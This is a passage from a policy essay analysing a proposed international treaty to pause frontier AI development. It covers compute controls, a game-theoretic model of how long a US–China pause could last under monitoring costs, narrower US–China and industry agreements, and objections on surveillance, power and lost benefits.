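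A slow connection can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because a request to attack a power grid takes up no more bandwidth than a request for a recipe. To catch the harmful ones, someone has to read the requests or restrict the chips to models known to be safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes locking a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre as promising. This could work for a model that only its developer has, but not for one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

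The draft treaty would barely restrict those models. GLM-5.3 runs on about three H100s, so an unregistered cluster of 16 could run five copies. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and that governments could safely let people run them. That may still be true of GLM-5.3, but the treaty would not stop criminals from using it to hack.

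A model that can do AI research would be a more serious problem for the treaty. Inspectors can interview 5,000 researchers about their work, but Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective if a few racks of chips could do the same work.

### How long two rivals could keep a pause

Even with every outsider under control, the United States and China would have to go on trusting each other for years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research, a, and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month:

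follower's monthly progress = a + δ·G

The second part shrinks as the follower gets closer. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

In a joint pause, both countries stop research and the gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. The later the follower secretly resumes research, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. It would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

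Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to comply. In his example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other finds out too late. If monitoring would detect a breach m times a month on average, the chance of missing it for w months is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2·e^(−mw), or m ≥ 0.383/w

Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the follower's catch-up time, w, is at least 6.9 months. It falls below that in month 18.9, and the agreement is then no longer worth keeping.

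If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The model stops applying then, because a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends and the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never reach an agreement.

The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration, and he says that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His more general result, that growing compute leaves less time to respond, holds up better when he varies the inputs. More evenly matched rivals have even less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months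 behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement would never start.

Gan's standard for deterrence is also low. In the example, monitoring at the minimum level would catch only 32 per cent of breaches in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable. A government that feared extinction would want much better odds. To catch 90 per cent at the start of the pause, m would have to be 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay.

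The MIRI draft partly addresses the shrinking window by letting its council limit how many new chips the world makes. With less new compute, catch-up times would fall more slowly. The draft's ban on research should also help, if members obey it.

The model leaves out third parties. Suppose the two countries also had to monitor a third, at the same cost and with no extra benefit. Their monitoring costs would double, which in Gan's example rules out cooperation from the start. This is only a rough extension of the model, since other members might share the costs, but it suggests that a pause between two countries could fail because of a third that never agreed to it.

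### Narrower agreements

Other proposals would require much less. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, considers how the two governments could keep criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. Kyle Chan suggests common safety guidelines for the models that companies in both countries offer, so that a criminal refused by one model can't switch to a laxer one. He also wants the governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up hotlines for a crisis in which someone disguises an attack on one country as the other's work.

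Since American and Chinese companies make nearly all the best models, only two governments and perhaps a dozen developers would have to join such an agreement. But Chan's guidelines focus on what models refuse to do, and users can cheaply remove those refusals from a downloaded model. To affect a developer like Z.ai, the guidelines would also have to cover the release of weights. In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon supports the proposals but doubts they are enough. He notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that made earlier arms control easier to verify.

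Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose something different in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rival powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. The nonproliferation part of the strategy is about terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse. A state could keep a dangerous model as long as it guarded it well. This lowers q, the chance that each holder lets a capability out, in the formula for the chance that it spreads, without requiring every holder to give it up. The strategy doesn't prevent a company from publishing its weights unless that company's government stops it.

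The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

| Design | Who has to comply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
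| MIRI draft | Nearly every state and developer with enough chips, willingly or not | Use of existing models |
| US–China measures against misuse | Two governments and their developers | Published weights, unless the guidelines cover them |
| Nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* | States and companies that hold chips or dangerous models | Continued development by those states |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Everyone else |

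Full compliance with the Accord's December commitments would make six companies easier to check, but it would not limit how much compute they use. None of the seven Chinese developers known for publishing capable models is among the six.

### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

A treaty this strict would be burdensome even if it worked. It would involve inspections of private buildings, interviews with scientists, and a register of equipment that even a small company can afford. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already do comparable things. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors, and slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector present.

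Those precedents fit data centres reasonably well but fit research less well. The closest parallel for research is the American rule that information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979, the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. A ban on publishing better training methods would affect far more people than that rule does.

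A second objection is that the treaty would give two governments enormous power over a technology that everyone uses. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a superintelligence they could control, perhaps just one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This reply is strong for anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but for others the treaty creates a certain concentration of power to avoid a speculative one. It also gives other members very little say. They can recommend amendments, but the council, which at first is only the United States and China, can adopt its own by consensus and bind everyone.

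Poorer countries may have a further complaint. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian warns that controls focused on restriction could hold back late-developing economies and widen the technological gap between countries. The draft offers members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian reactors, but its limits would preserve the existing order, in which a few countries own most of the chips.

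Everyone would also lose the benefits of better models, for example in medicine. The draft reduces this loss by permitting existing models and research on specific applications. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the loss. But the loss grows the longer the halt lasts, and they leave open the conditions for ending it. They mention one possible condition, a consensus among experts that methods for making an AI pursue its developers' intended goals (alignment methods) work. Finke thinks governments will want to know how the halt would end before they sign. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume.

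No major government wants such a treaty, which is the most obvious objection to it. Scher and colleagues accept this and describe how the United States and China could build up to it, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That is encouraging about inspections, but those treaties left both sides with thousands of warheads, whereas this one would ask both to stop trying to win. The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave running, and each year spent building up to the treaty adds stronger models to that group.
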